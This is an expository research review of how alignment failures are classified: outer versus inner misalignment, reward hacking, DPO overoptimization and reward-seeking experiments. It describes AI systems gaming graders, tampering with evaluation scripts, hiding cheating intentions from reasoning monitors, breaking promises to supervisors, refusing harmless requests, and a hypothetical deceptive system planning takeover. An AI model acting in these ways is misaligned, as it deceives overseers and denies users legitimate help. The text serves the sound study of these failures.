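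Many ordinary defects belong to neither type. A chatbot that repeats a joke about putting glue on pizza as serious advice has made what Shah and colleagues call a mistake. They leave mistakes out of their plan because they think testing and other standard safety engineering can deal with them. Mode collapse is harder to classify. Suppose two answers to a request for a story are almost equally good, the reward model correctly scores them 2.0 and 1.9, and the reference model writes them equally often. The best policy under a KL penalty writes the slightly better story 73% of the time when $\beta = 0.1$ and more than 99% of the time when $\beta = 0.02$. The scores are right and the prompt is familiar, so the policy has neither hacked its reward nor misgeneralized its goal, but at the lower $\beta$ users who ask for a story will nearly always get the same one.

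## Whether a failure can be assigned to one type

Mode collapse is neither goal misgeneralization nor reward hacking, and some other failures fit both types. Ji, Qiu and colleagues (2023) acknowledge this overlap in *AI Alignment*, the survey that sets out the RICE objectives. Their example is a chatbot trained to be helpful, honest and harmless that occasionally gives a harmful answer in full detail. If such an answer would earn a low reward, the chatbot has misgeneralized its goal. If labelers gave detailed answers high rewards because they seemed more helpful, the same answer is reward hacking.

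Someone with the training data could often classify a failure by checking how the labelers scored similar answers. But if the labelers never saw a similar answer, the classification depends on how they would have scored one. Alignment researchers have argued about such cases mostly in terms of outer and inner misalignment.

### Wishes, blueprint and behavior

Hubinger and colleagues introduced that division in a 2019 paper about mesa-optimizers. In their account, outer alignment means that the training objective matches what the designers want, and inner alignment that a mesa-optimizer's objective matches the training objective.

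A later version of the distinction between inner and outer misalignment applies to any trained model and compares three objectives. The ideal objective is what the designers want, the design objective is the one they actually train with, and the revealed objective is the one that best describes the system's behavior. Outer misalignment is a gap between the ideal and design objectives, and inner misalignment is a gap between the design and revealed objectives. The boat in CoastRunners did what its design objective rewarded, so its misalignment was outer. The CoinRun agents' design objective matched the ideal one but their behavior did not, so their misalignment was inner.

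### A quiz about pull requests

Rohin Shah, later the first author of Google DeepMind's 2025 safety plan, argued in January 2023 that researchers should stop sorting failures this way. A few months earlier he had given more than ten full-time alignment researchers an informal quiz about an AI system that writes pull requests, which are proposed changes to a program's code. During training, programmers check each pull request and merge it if it is useful, which earns the system a reward. The programmers never make a mistake. After its release, the system builds farms where people must spend all day merging pull requests that add useless print statements.

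Shah also described a deceptive version, with the same training and the same correct judgements, in which the system noticed that it was in training. It wrote useful pull requests to make people think it was helpful, while already planning to take over the world and build the farms.

Most of the researchers classified the basic version as outer misalignment, and almost all classified the deceptive version as inner. These answers conflict, because the deceptive version is the basic version with more detail. The basic version leaves open whether that detail is true, so if the detail makes the failure inner, the basic version should count as ambiguous at best.

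Shah gave no exact counts. He reported that people changed their minds quickly once they discussed the question, so the quiz is better evidence about first reactions than about considered views. The answers can also be consistent if "outer" meant "probably outer". A researcher who expected deception in only one such case in five could reasonably give both answers. One commenter on Shah's post described reasoning this way, but Shah expected most researchers to find deception fairly likely given the basic version.

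Shah guessed that people classify a failure by what its description mentions. They call it outer if the description covers only the training process, and inner if it covers the model's reasoning. That can't work as a classification, because most failures involve both a training process that produced a faulty model and harmful behavior by that model. The 2025 safety plan's explanations of misalignment overlap in the same way. Shah also considered that some people might label any deliberate deception inner and everything else outer. He disliked this rule because the great majority of catastrophic scenarios involve deception.

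### Three rules and what they leave open

Shah tried three ways to make the division precise: by objective, by generalization and by root cause. The table applies two of them to the quiz, with two readings of each.

| Rule | Choice it requires | Basic version | Deceptive version |
|---|---|---|---|
| By objective | The design objective is how well the code works, as a programmer evaluates it | Inner | Inner |
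| By objective | The design objective is the chance that a programmer merges the code | Outer | Outer |
| By generalization | Good feedback rewards good outputs | Inner | Inner |
| By generalization | Good feedback rewards good outputs written for the right reasons | Ambiguous | Outer |

No row matches the researchers' usual pair of answers, outer for the basic version and inner for the deceptive one.

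Applying the rule by objective means finding where the three objectives differ. During training, useful code and merged code were the same thing, so either could be the design objective. They differ only on the farms, where people merge useless code. Choosing between them requires deciding what reward the programmers "would have" given in a situation that never came up. CoinRun avoids this difficulty because its reward is a line of code that works the same way everywhere.

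RLHF seems to avoid this problem too, since a reward model can score any answer, but someone must still choose what counts as the design objective. Suppose the reward model for the Llama 2 model that refused to explain how to kill a process scored the refusal above a normal answer. The misalignment is outer if the reward model is the design objective, but inner if the objective is the raters' judgement and they would have preferred the normal answer. A commenter on Shah's post objected, and Shah agreed, that a reward nobody gave during training is a strange basis for classifying what went wrong, because it cannot have influenced the model.

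Assigning a failure to one type is even harder when the task is narrow. A reward for correct answers seems right for a question-answering system, but the system could earn more of it by kidnapping people and making them ask easy questions. Whether the reward is at fault depends on whether one expects the reward function or the rest of the training process to rule out kidnapping.

The rule by generalization uses only the feedback that the model actually received. Bad feedback on the training data means outer misalignment, and bad behavior despite good feedback means inner misalignment. Shah thought this rule was closer to what developers can do, since they can repair a bad feedback process or respond to poor generalization with more varied training data. But changing only the definition of good feedback can move the deceptive version from inner to outer, even though the model, the data and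 the harm stay the same.

Because the programmers in the quiz were infallible, it did not cover how to classify a failure when some of the feedback is wrong. The labelers for InstructGPT often disagreed with each other, so any large dataset of human preferences almost certainly contains some bad labels. If one bad label is enough for outer misalignment, every chatbot failure is outer. Shah made a similar point in the comments by asking how many pieces of bad feedback it would take.

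The rule also needs a date on which training ends. For systems that keep learning, Shah suggests picking a moment and treating everything before it as training data. Suppose RLHF raters first approved of some kind of flattery in the third round of comparisons. Later flattery may count as poor generalization if the cutoff falls before that round, but the cause is bad feedback if the cutoff falls after it.

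Richard Ngo's idea of classifying failures by root cause handles mixed cases better. Failures are sorted by whether the main cause was incorrect rewards or the model's inductive biases, meaning its tendency to learn some patterns more readily than others. In *Outer vs inner misalignment*, Ngo suggests measuring how much the training rewards would have had to change to prevent the failure. The misalignment is outer if correcting a few examples would have been enough, and inner if even large corrections would have done little. CoinRun still counts as inner, because no reward was wrong and the fix was to move the coin.

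Shah considered this an improvement on the other rules but hard to make precise, since a failure often has no single root cause. Another difficulty, which Ngo acknowledges, is that the answer changes as developers find new ways to assign rewards. If they learn to base rewards on a network's internal activity, they could penalize the plan to build farms as it forms, and the deceptive version would become an outer failure. Ngo welcomes this, because it turns an obscure problem into one that developers can see and correct. But it is awkward for a classification, since two people could classify the same failure differently just because they had different tools in mind.

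### What the defenders keep

Ngo's essay predates Shah's and does not depend on any single definition. It starts with a test much like the rule by objective. In a new environment, a trained policy can behave well, behave incompetently, or competently do something undesirable. In the last case, the misalignment is outer if the original reward function would give the behavior a high score and inner if it would give a low one. Ngo considers this test workable when the new environment resembles the old one, as when a program that learned Go against other programs plays a person. After a large change, there may be many reasonable ways to extend the reward function, and the distinction becomes less clear.

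He prefers to define misalignment by what a policy is trying to achieve. A goal here is an internal representation of some feature of outcomes that correlates strongly with how highly the policy values those outcomes. The goal is final if the correlation remains after controlling for other features, and instrumental if much of it disappears. This would help with the quiz, because useful code is only an instrumental goal for the deceptive system. DeepMind found some evidence of such representations in an agent trained on the game Quake III, which has neurons that respond when an opponent takes its flag. The definition would be much harder to apply to a chatbot. It also counts a policy without goals as neither aligned nor misaligned, so it might not cover a chatbot that pads its answers out of habit.

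Ngo's last version deals with models that keep learning after release. If better feedback could have changed the model's goals in time to prevent the harm, the failure is outer. If the goals resist correction, it may be inner, depending on how they formed. He declines to say whether the limit should be 10 training steps or 100,000, and argues that the concept is useful as a spectrum. This defence is reasonable, but a spectrum does not sort failures into two groups. Ngo also gives reward tampering its own category because it fits neither heading well.

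A commenter on Shah's post defended the two categories more directly, for training that rewards only outward behavior. The commenter argued that both versions of the quiz are then inner misalignment, because training never rewarded the system for doing something its programmers did not want. Most RLHF works this way, since raters and reward models judge answers. But the commenter also thought that training which ignores a model's internal state was almost certainly a terrible plan, and that the two terms lose their meaning once feedback depends on a model's thoughts. Shah replied that this was the generalization-based rule with one definition of good feedback. He thought one could extend it to feedback on a model's reasons, but that most real failures would still be a complicated mix.

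Shah proposed using the division for planning. Developers would first decide what counts as good feedback, then build a process that supplies it, and then search for new situations in which the model would still act badly. The 2025 safety plan follows this outline fairly closely, with amplified oversight for the feedback and robust training for the new situations. Ji and colleagues also organize their survey around research methods, with separate headings for feedback and distribution shift. They count a model's internal reasoning as behavior, so a method that detects and penalizes deceptive reasoning would belong under learning from feedback. Researchers can use this organization to classify a method, but the chatbot with the harmful answer is still hard to assign to one type.

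### One hard problem or two harder ones

In *Inner and outer alignment decompose one hard problem into two extremely hard problems* (2022), Alex Turner objects to the plan itself, which has three steps: write a loss function that very accurately captures what people want, train the AI on it, and get the AI to care only about optimizing it. He calls the first step robust grading and thinks it is probably harder than the whole alignment problem. The grade would have to remain accurate even when a very capable system searched for ways to raise it.

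According to Turner, nobody needs such a function. A loss function is a tool for shaping a model during training, and it can produce a good model without being a good description of what people want. Turner also considers making the AI care about its grade unnecessary and very difficult.

In RLHF, better inner alignment in the strict sense, where the model cares about the reward itself, could make the model worse if the reward is imperfect. Suppose raters reward honest answers. The developers presumably want a model that values honesty, but the reward measures the raters' approval. A model perfectly aligned with that reward would want approval, and would tell a convincing lie whenever it expected the raters to believe it.

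Experiments with reward models partly support Turner. Shang and colleagues found that some errors in a reward help training. But Gao and colleagues' overoptimization experiments show that a policy can follow a proxy's errors until quality falls, whether or not maximizing the proxy is its goal. A rough reward may improve a model at first and later make it worse, so developers still need to know where the reward is wrong.

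One can also accept most of Turner's argument and keep a two-part plan, in which developers specify suitable rewards and then make sure that the policy performs well on them in the situations it will meet. This plan no longer requires the model itself to care about reward. The two parts could be sufficient for a good result without being necessary.

### Changing what a model believes about its grader

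The two versions of the quiz differ in why the system wrote useful code, which cannot be determined from a record of its outputs. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) ran experiments to look for such reasons in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*. They call a model reward-seeking to the extent that its behavior depends on what it believes is rewarded by its grader, the automated process that scores its outputs. If the grader rewards what users want, a reward-seeking model behaves identically to one that serves its users. The team therefore gave models false beliefs in which what the grader rewards conflicts with what users want.

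They wrote descriptions of worlds in which, for example, OpenAI's grader prefers one style of Python code and users prefer another. A language model turned each description into about 4,600 documents, such as memos, news articles and style guides. The team then fine-tuned one copy of a model on these documents and another copy on documents with the preferences reversed. If $R$ is the share of answers in a given style, the measure is

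$$\Delta = \operatorname{logit} R(\text{grader for, users against}) - \operatorname{logit} R(\text{grader against, users for})$$

where $\operatorname{logit} p = \ln\frac{p}{1-p}$. A positive value means that the model sides with the grader. The logit keeps the measure useful for styles that a model already uses nearly always or nearly never.

Earlier attempts with only one authority had failed. The team trained a model to please OpenAI's leadership and then taught it that EU law required a certain style. The model adopted the style, reasoning that the leadership must want to follow EU law. Placing two authorities in conflict rules out that explanation.

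To check the method, Højmark and colleagues trained three versions of the open model gpt-oss-120b to please the grader, the users or the leadership. The measure identified the right authority in most tests, but the version trained to please users leaned slightly toward the grader in three of four evaluations. The team attributes this to weak training of that version and to the original model's preference for the grader. The change in a model's score over training is therefore more informative than a small positive score.

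They then tested four checkpoints from a reinforcement learning run of OpenAI's o3 that aimed at capabilities and included no safety training. Averaged over 14 coding evaluations, the models sided with the grader more as training continued, while their choices between other authorities changed much less. The increase was clear in two of the four main evaluations, and the results were mixed in the other two.

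The most striking result comes from a test of honesty in which the model has to promise a supervisor not to use a file-editing tool, but can finish its work only by using it. The table shows how often the model broke its promise.

| Checkpoint | Belief that the grader rewards finishing the task | Belief that the grader rewards honesty | Gap in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 0.7 |
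| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 4.2 |

In every condition, the documents attributed the opposite preference to OpenAI's leadership. A second task, in which the model could falsify regulatory reports, produced the same pattern. At the early checkpoint, both sets of documents lowered the rate of broken promises well below its original level, possibly because they made the model think about honesty. The difference in rates between the two beliefs is therefore more meaningful than either rate alone.

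The effect may not be general. vigji (2026), in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, tried to repeat the experiment on Olmo 3, an open model with published checkpoints from before and after RLVR, and did not find the effect. This was a course project on a different model, so it casts little doubt on the o3 result, but it suggests that training with verifiable rewards does not always produce reward-seeking.

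Even a perfect measurement of reward-seeking would not settle whether the failure was outer or inner. Højmark and colleagues compare reward-seeking to the behavior of the CoinRun agents, whose rewards were correct, but they also found that wrong rewards can encourage it. A version of gpt-oss-120b that other researchers had trained to cheat on tests shifted toward the grader by an average of 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the original model. For a second model, Kimi K2.5, the shift rose from 2 points to 15. The o3 results do not show how much of the change came from rewards for bad outputs rather than good ones.

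The method cannot separate the two versions of the quiz either, because a system that wants approval for its own sake and one that seeks approval to gain power later both respond to beliefs about the grader. Højmark and colleagues deliberately include both in their definition. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* describes reward-seeking as one of a family of motives that succeed in training, with no sharp boundaries between them. Some models also recognized when a task was testing their loyalties. One reasoned that it should side with users because graders would reward that, so its apparent loyalty to users was itself reward-seeking.

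### Which traits spread during training

Other research measures why a trait becomes more common. In Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), van der Weij and colleagues introduced a framework for this called trait selection decomposition. They want to replace qualitative arguments about training pressures with measurements, so that developers can find and change the pressure that makes a bad trait spread.

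Similar work borrows from population genetics. The Price equation splits the change in a trait's average level, $\bar z$, into two parts:

$$\Delta \bar z = \frac{\operatorname{Cov}(w,z)}{\bar w} + \frac{\mathbb{E}(w\,\Delta z)}{\bar w}$$

In biology, $w$ is the number of offspring, and in reinforcement learning it corresponds to how strongly training reinforces an answer. The first term is selection, which is positive if answers with more of the trait get more reinforcement. The second term is transmission, the change in the trait from one round to the next. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) applied the equation to features inside a language model during training on school mathematics problems. A feature's initial correlation with reward was associated with the direction in which the feature changed, although the size and course of the change varied.

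*Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives a simpler rule for GRPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm that scores several answers to the same prompt relative to each other. If a behavior appears in a share $p$ of the answers, and those answers have an average advantage $\bar A$ over the rest of their group, each batch changes the behavior's weight on a logarithmic scale by

$$\Delta\theta = k\,p\,\bar A$$

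where $k$ is a constant of the training recipe. A behavior in 10% of answers with an advantage of 0.5 gains $0.05k$ per batch. One in 1% of answers with an advantage of 2 gains only $0.02k$, although the reward favors it four times as strongly. The report's developers found that prevalence before reinforcement learning and advantage under the reward together predicted later behavior better than prevalence alone.

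These two factors roughly match the two sides of Ngo's rule. Prevalence reflects what the model already tended to do, and advantage reflects the rewards. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* similarly separates selection in training from prior tendencies. In the GRPO rule the two factors multiply, so halving either one halves the growth, and neither is the main cause. Better measurements would therefore not identify a single root cause, but a developer could use them to find out which factor is easier to change.

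They could also show when a standard remedy will make the problem worse. More varied levels helped the CoinRun agents because pursuing the wrong goal then earned less reward. A reward-seeking model that correctly predicts what each grader will reward does just as well when the tasks vary. Van der Weij and colleagues predict that, for a fixed amount of computation, more varied training favors strategies that work everywhere, including reward-seeking. In a toy model in *Physics of RL*, enough variety in training can make reward-seeking dominant, however unlikely it is at the start. A developer who diagnosed such a model with goal misgeneralization and responded by training it on a wider range of tasks might therefore strengthen its reward-seeking.

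## Dividing the problems by what the model exploits

Researchers devised the older classifications for a pipeline with human raters, a reward model and a policy, but many developers now leave out at least one of these parts. DPO drops the separate reward model, RLAIF drops the human raters, and RLVR drops both. The failures that researchers blamed on these parts still occur without them. Models trained with DPO still pad their answers, and coding agents trained on unit tests sometimes pass the tests without solving the problem. Some researchers therefore classify failures by what the model exploits to get a high score, which works for any training method that has a score to raise.

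### What the newer methods do to the older classifications

The table shows how many of the 23 entries in Casper and colleagues' catalogue lose their place under each newer method, and how each method affects the other two classifications.

| Method | Stage entries that lose their place | Links between objectives | Type of failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 7 of 23 (reward model and joint training) | The reward model and policy merge | Harder to determine |
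| RLAIF | 7 of 23 (those about human raters) | All three remain, with an AI judge's choices as the target | Much as before |
| RLVR | 17 of 23 (all but the policy entries) | A program takes the reward model's place | Easier to determine |

Most of the problems that DPO leaves without a stage still exist. A DPO-trained policy has an implicit reward, $\beta \log(\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$, which can give too much credit for length just as a separate reward model can. But the rule places each problem according to whether it would remain if the reward model scored every answer as people would. Correcting DPO's implicit reward always changes the policy too, so the rule cannot separate reward-model problems from policy problems.

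The seven entries displaced under RLAIF concern people who are biased, careless, poorly informed or easy to mislead. An AI judge has its own faults, and better working conditions would not fix them as they might help human contractors. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) point out in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* that the reward inherits the judge's blind spots and linguistic biases. Some of the mistakes that 40 contractors make cancel out, whereas a single judge may make the same mistake on every similar pair.

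RLVR leaves only the catalogue's six policy entries in place. The catalogue lists reward hacking under the reward model, but reward hacking is still possible with RLVR because a program that checks final answers cannot distinguish sound reasoning from a lucky guess.

Lambert and Calandra concluded that DPO reduces objective mismatch between the reward model and the policy by training them together, but makes it harder to study either one separately. The problems of choosing preference data and evaluating the finished model remain.

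DPO also complicates the division between outer and inner misalignment. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) proves that a policy trained with DPO is always optimal for its own implicit reward, given the KL penalty. If that reward counts as the training objective, every failure is outer misalignment by definition, because the policy can never depart from the objective. To keep the distinction, researchers have to compare the policy with the preference labels instead. The distinction is easier to apply with RLVR because the reward, as in CoinRun, is a fixed rule that developers can run on new answers.

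### Overoptimization without a separate reward model

DPO would prevent overoptimization if the only cause were a policy finding errors in a separate reward model. Rafailov and colleagues tested this in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, using language models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters that summarized Reddit posts. They trained the models with DPO and two related methods that have different loss functions, IPO and SLiC, each at seven strengths of the KL constraint. GPT-4 compared the summaries with human-written ones.

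With all three methods (DPO, IPO and SLiC), win rates rose and then fell as the policy moved away from the reference model. Under loose constraints, performance peaked after about a quarter of the data. The smallest model deteriorated almost immediately, while IPO and the largest model deteriorated less. For DPO and SLiC, the accuracy of the implicit reward had little or no correlation with the win rate, so accuracy did not reliably predict quality even though these methods merge the reward model and the policy.

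Length accounts for part of the problem. The smaller models' implicit rewards tracked length more closely than the larger models' did. But when Rafailov and colleagues added a correction for length, performance still declined after a certain point. *Reward Bias Substitution* argues that fixing one bias redirects optimization toward others, which would explain this decline.

The cause may differ from the one in ordinary RLHF, where the policy writes new answers and a reward model scores some of them wrongly. Standard DPO never scores the policy's own answers during training. Its loss depends only on the relative probabilities of the answers in each pair, which leaves the rest of the distribution largely unconstrained. Suppose two raters disagree about answers 1 and 2, nobody has rated answer 3, and the reference model writes all three equally often. The loss is lowest whenever answers 1 and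 2 are equally likely. A policy can achieve this by writing each of them half the time, or by writing answer 3 99.8% of the time and each of the other two 0.1% of the time. It is hard to call the second policy exploitation, since writing answer 3 does not lower the loss.

*Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization* (Im, Danieli and colleagues, 2026) applies the same idea to likelihood displacement, in which the preferred answer becomes less probable along with the rejected one. In the paper's example, a model gives answer A a probability of 0.4 and answers B and C 0.3 each, and a rater prefers B to A. DPO could learn this preference by lowering A to 0.20 and B to 0.25 (these two figures are invented). B would then be more likely than A, but the unrated answer C would rise to 0.55. Moving A to 0.31 and B to 0.39 would teach the same preference and leave C at 0.3.

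Their remedy is a penalty for changing the combined probability of the two rated answers, adjusted for length. On an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the penalty raised scores on a test of chat quality by more than 20% in relative terms and scores on general benchmarks by more than 9%. They also found that a few tokens (words or word pieces) cause much of the displacement. Under DPO, the most affected token in a typical answer became roughly 20,000 times less likely, while most tokens changed far less. This helps explain how a model can write better answers while the probability of its preferred training answers falls.

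According to Im and colleagues, no single explanation of overoptimization yet covers all the methods in DPO's family. Better data would not remove every cause. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (2025) describes a case in which DPO fails even with unlimited comparisons and perfect optimization, because the model cannot represent the true rewards. What it learns then depends on how often raters compared each pair.

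### One score for many qualities

Wang and colleagues start from something that all these methods share. Write $r^\star(x,y)$ for the true reward, meaning how well an answer does what developers want, and $\tilde r(x,y)$ for the proxy reward. The proxy gap is

$$\Delta(x,y) = r^\star(x,y) - \tilde r(x,y)$$

Reward hacking occurs when training shifts probability toward answers with a higher proxy reward and a lower true reward. The gap between the two rewards for a single answer means little, because adding a constant to every proxy score would change the gap without changing the policy. Comparing how the two rewards rank answers is more informative, and the survey uses this comparison to define a misspecified reward.

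Wang and colleagues attribute the gap to the reward compressing many qualities into one score. If $z$ stands for qualities such as truthfulness, tone and safety, the evaluator computes $e(x,y) = C(z;x,y)$, where $C$ discards some of the information, so very different answers can receive the same score. Their Proxy Compression Hypothesis attributes reward hacking to this compression, to amplification as optimization pushes the policy toward high-scoring answers, and to co-adaptation as the evaluator and policy adjust to each other.

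An invented example shows how the first two interact. A program gives a mathematical proof 1 point if its last line is correct and 0 otherwise. Before training, a model writes a valid proof in 5% of attempts and a fabricated one with the correct last line in 20%. Both kinds get 1 point, so the pass rate is 25%. Under the formula for the best policy with a KL penalty, training with $\beta = 0.1$ raises the pass rate to almost 100% but still leaves four fabricated proofs for every valid one. Compression has hidden the fabrication, but the model has not become worse, because valid proofs have also become more common, rising from 5% to 20% of attempts.

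Now suppose that valid proofs are longer and that a length penalty costs them 0.2 points.

| Output | Before training | Mild optimization ($\beta = 1$) | Strong optimization ($\beta = 0.1$) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid proof | 5% | 8% | 3% |
| Fabricated proof with correct last line | 20% | 39% | 97% |
| Failed attempt | 75% | 53% | Under 0.1% |

Mild optimization still helps, but strong optimization makes valid proofs rarer than they were at the start, while the pass rate keeps rising. A small difference in difficulty is enough to make a blind spot produce the rise and fall in quality that Gao and colleagues measured.

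Co-adaptation begins when developers respond. They might score each step of the proof, and the model might then learn to write steps that only look sound. The survey's best example comes from Baker and colleagues (2025), who used one model to monitor another's written reasoning and catch it cheating on coding tasks. This worked better than monitoring its actions alone. But when they made the monitor's verdict part of training, models could learn to hide their intentions in the reasoning and keep cheating.

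Each force has its own remedies. Developers can reduce compression with separate scores for separate qualities, rewards for individual steps, or detailed rubrics. They can limit amplification by stopping early or keeping the policy close to its reference model. They can counter co-adaptation by repeatedly retraining the evaluator on the policy's latest outputs, though this process must still be grounded in human preferences. The survey describes one system in which a model trained only on its own judgements often failed to become a reliable evaluator.

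The survey's claim that reward hacking is inevitable goes further than this argument supports. Some compression is unavoidable, but in the example the harm depended on the cost difference and the strength of optimization. The hypothesis also has no measure of compression, so nobody can yet test whether a reward that discards more information leads to more hacking.

### Four levels of exploitation

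Wang and colleagues sort reward hacking into four levels and expect models to move up them as they become more capable.

At the *feature level*, the model produces more of some surface trait that correlates with high scores. Singhal and colleagues (2023) found that answers grew longer during RLHF and attributed a large part of the measured improvement to length. Scoring individual reasoning steps does not necessarily prevent this. Zheng and colleagues (2025) found that models trained to score steps gave longer ones higher scores even when the logic was the same.

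At the *representation level*, the model produces the result that the evaluator checks but skips the intended work. Chen and colleagues (2025) studied reasoning models given prompts with hints, and found that reinforcement learning made the models rely on the hints more but did not make them correspondingly more likely to mention the hints. An evaluator that saw only a correct answer and a plausible explanation would have no reason to mark the response down.

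*Evaluator-level* exploitation targets weaknesses in the judge, reward model or checking program. In *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning*, Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained models to answer questions about images but refuse risky requests. Their simplest reward depended mainly on whether the model answered or refused. A second also gave points for words shared with a reference answer. The third also gave points for naming things in the image and deducted points for words in neither the reference answer nor a list of the image's contents. A much larger model then judged how often the trained models had hacked the reward, for instance by refusing harmless requests.

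| Model size (parameters) | Answer or refuse only | With reference answer | With keyword check of the image |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 billion | 42.6% | 25.5% | 27.7% |
| 4 billion | 33.2% | 16.6% | 20.0% |
| 8 billion | 19.1% | 14.5% | 17.2% |
| 32 billion | 18.3% | 11.9% | 14.1% |

The keyword check was meant to reward attention to the image, but hacking became slightly more common at every model size. A model could earn the points by naming objects without using them to answer the question. With 320 test prompts, the difference for the smallest model is only about seven answers, so the agreement across four sizes is more convincing than any single comparison. In a separate test on questions about charts, a large model checked the visual evidence instead of keywords, and hacking fell from 10.0% to 8.5%. Yao and colleagues attribute the drop to the more reliable verifier, although the task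 was also different.

At the *environment level*, the model interferes with the tests, logs or tools used to measure its work. For example, in the coding environments of Anthropic's November 2025 study, an agent could tamper with the evaluation scripts instead of solving the problem. Other cases look similar but involve no training reward. Meinke and colleagues (2024), for instance, reported that some models tried to disable oversight, but the goal that conflicted with oversight came from the prompt.

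The levels suggest where a developer should look. Padding calls for a change to the score, and tampering calls for tests the agent cannot edit. But the boundaries between levels are loose. The survey's table puts sycophancy at the feature level, while its text also describes a deeper form, in which a model builds an argument around the user's beliefs and leaves out counterevidence. Keyword stuffing exploits a weak evaluator through a surface trait of the answer, so it fits two levels. Hardcoding the expected outputs of a unit test counts as an environment-level case, although it leaves the test unchanged.

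The evaluator level also combines a weakness in the judge with an ability in the model. Wang and colleagues describe the policy at this level as treating its evaluator as something to manipulate. Yet one of their examples is a 3D generator that produces figures with several faces because its evaluator scores only flat images. Trial and error could produce this result even if the generator had no representation of its evaluator. Their evidence that people can manipulate AI judges comes largely from attacks by researchers, and they acknowledge that such attacks do not show a policy doing the same.

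Evidence that models move up the levels as they improve is mixed. Larger models hacked less under all three rewards in the image experiments, and larger DPO models relied less on length. But the survey cites tests in which larger models were more sycophantic, apparently because they were better at inferring what users believed. More capable models may rely less on crude exploits and find subtler ones, a change that a single hacking rate would not reveal.

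### Tracing failures to design choices

*From RLHF to Direct Alignment*, a survey from January 2026, describes methods by how they model preferences, how they keep the policy near its reference, and whether they collect new data during training. It then traces six failures to particular causes. The last column of the table shows where each failure would go in Wang and colleagues' scheme.

| Failure | Cause | Suggested remedy | Level of exploitation |
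|---|---|---|---|
| Overoptimization | Error in the proxy reward | Early stopping, KL penalty | Combines the feature and representation levels |
| Padding | Bias in the reward model | Normalizing for length | Feature |
| Mode collapse | Weak regularization | Stronger KL penalty | None |
| Preference collapse (minority preferences disappear) | No regularization | Regularization that preserves the mix of preferences | None |
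| Likelihood displacement | Asymmetry in DPO's updates | IPO, regularization | None |
| Distribution shift | Limits of a fixed dataset | Collecting data during training | None, though it creates openings |

Classifying failures by design choice covers several that involve no obvious exploit, but it leaves out the environment level. For example, none of the three choices determines whether a coding agent can edit its own tests.

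Some of the causes are also less certain than the table implies. The survey attributes mode collapse to overly strong KL penalties in its introduction but to overly weak regularization in its table. The table's explanation is more plausible for training that maximizes a reward, because a weaker penalty lets the policy concentrate on the highest-scoring answer. A team that followed the introduction would weaken the penalty and probably make mode collapse worse.

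Likelihood displacement, in which preferred answers become less probable during training, has several proposed causes. One, listed in the table, is that DPO lowers the probability of rejected answers faster than it raises that of preferred ones. Im and colleagues emphasize that the loss does not hold the total probability of the rated answers constant. Rafailov and colleagues note that some decline is expected when the reference model has already been trained on the preferred answers, since any movement away from that model tends to make them less likely. In their experiments, win rates rose at first as these probabilities fell, so preventing any decline might also prevent some of the improvement.

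The survey also describes DPO's overoptimization as identical to that of RLHF. The curves are similar, but Rafailov and colleagues suggest that the causes may differ. If they do, a classification by cause should separate the two, because a more accurate reward model can help RLHF but not a method without one.

### Whether training creates failures or amplifies them

Calling a failure exploitation implies that training produced it, or at least made it more common. Yao and colleagues tried to separate failures that reinforcement learning created from those the model already had. Their simplest reward shows how training could create such failures. The model gained 3 points for refusing a risky request and lost 3 for answering it. It gained 1.5 points for answering a harmless request and lost 1.5 for refusing it. In the main training set, 36% of the requests were risky, so a model that refused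 everything would average about 0.12 points, and one that answered everything would average about −0.12. The reward also subtracted 0.01 points for every word, which further favored short refusals.

The reward gave 2 points for refusing a request whose risk was unclear and 0.5 for answering it. When Yao and colleagues added such requests to the training and test sets, the smallest model's hacking rate rose from 42.6% to 48.1%.

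To measure what training added, they introduced the newly rewarded failure rate. This is the rate of hacking among answers that the reward scored higher than the starting model's answers to the same prompts. In several settings, this rate was higher than the overall hacking rate, so they concluded that training actively creates failures.

The measure does not support that conclusion by itself, because it does not account for whether the starting model had already failed. Suppose a model wrongly refuses the same 40 of 100 requests before and after training. Training shortens 30 of the refusals, which raises their reward, and improves 20 good answers. Of the 50 answers with higher rewards, 30 are failures, so the newly rewarded failure rate is 60%, compared with an overall rate of 40%. Yet training created no new failures. The measure does show that the reward favors bad answers, which is a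 useful but different finding.

Direct comparisons are better evidence. The judge scored the answers of the 32-billion-parameter model trained with the simplest reward below the starting model's on 54.9% of prompts. The starting model had learned mainly from harmless requests with helpful answers, so this training probably introduced many of the unnecessary refusals. Confirming this would require counting the prompts that the starting model handled well and the trained model did not.

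Even that count would depend on how many times the starting model answered each prompt. The best policy under a KL penalty reweights the reference model's probabilities, so it cannot produce an answer to which the reference model gives zero probability. A refusal that appears once in 1,000 attempts before training and in half of them afterward is an amplified behavior, but a user would reasonably call it new. To distinguish amplified behaviors from new ones, a developer needs to sample the model repeatedly on each prompt before training.

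The results also suggest that an imperfect reward does not always make a model worse. When the reward included the reference answer, average quality improved at every size, by between 0.01 and 0.48 points on a ten-point scale. Between 26% and 42% of individual answers still got worse, so a higher average can hide a good deal of harm.

How much a flaw matters also depends on the training algorithm. In another experiment, the reward gave 5 points for one exact refusal sentence and usually penalized anything else. Models trained with GRPO hacked it in 48% to 53% of cases, and those trained with another algorithm, RLOO, in 67% to 68%. A classification by what models exploit does not capture this difference. The exact rates may not carry over to RLHF, because all the rewards in the study were automated and all the models came from one family.

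### Failures with nothing to exploit

Wang and colleagues list goal misgeneralization among the synonyms and close relatives of reward hacking. Grouping the two removes the main distinction in the division by type of failure, which helps developers choose between correcting the reward and varying the training. The CoinRun agents had no proxy gap to exploit, because their reward was correct. When the coin moved, they scored badly by the measure their developers had chosen, while reward hackers score well by it.

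One could extend compression to cover the choice of training situations, since levels that always place the coin at the end discard information about what the designers want. That would include CoinRun in the scheme, but "exploit" would lose its meaning, because the agents gained nothing by ignoring the coin.

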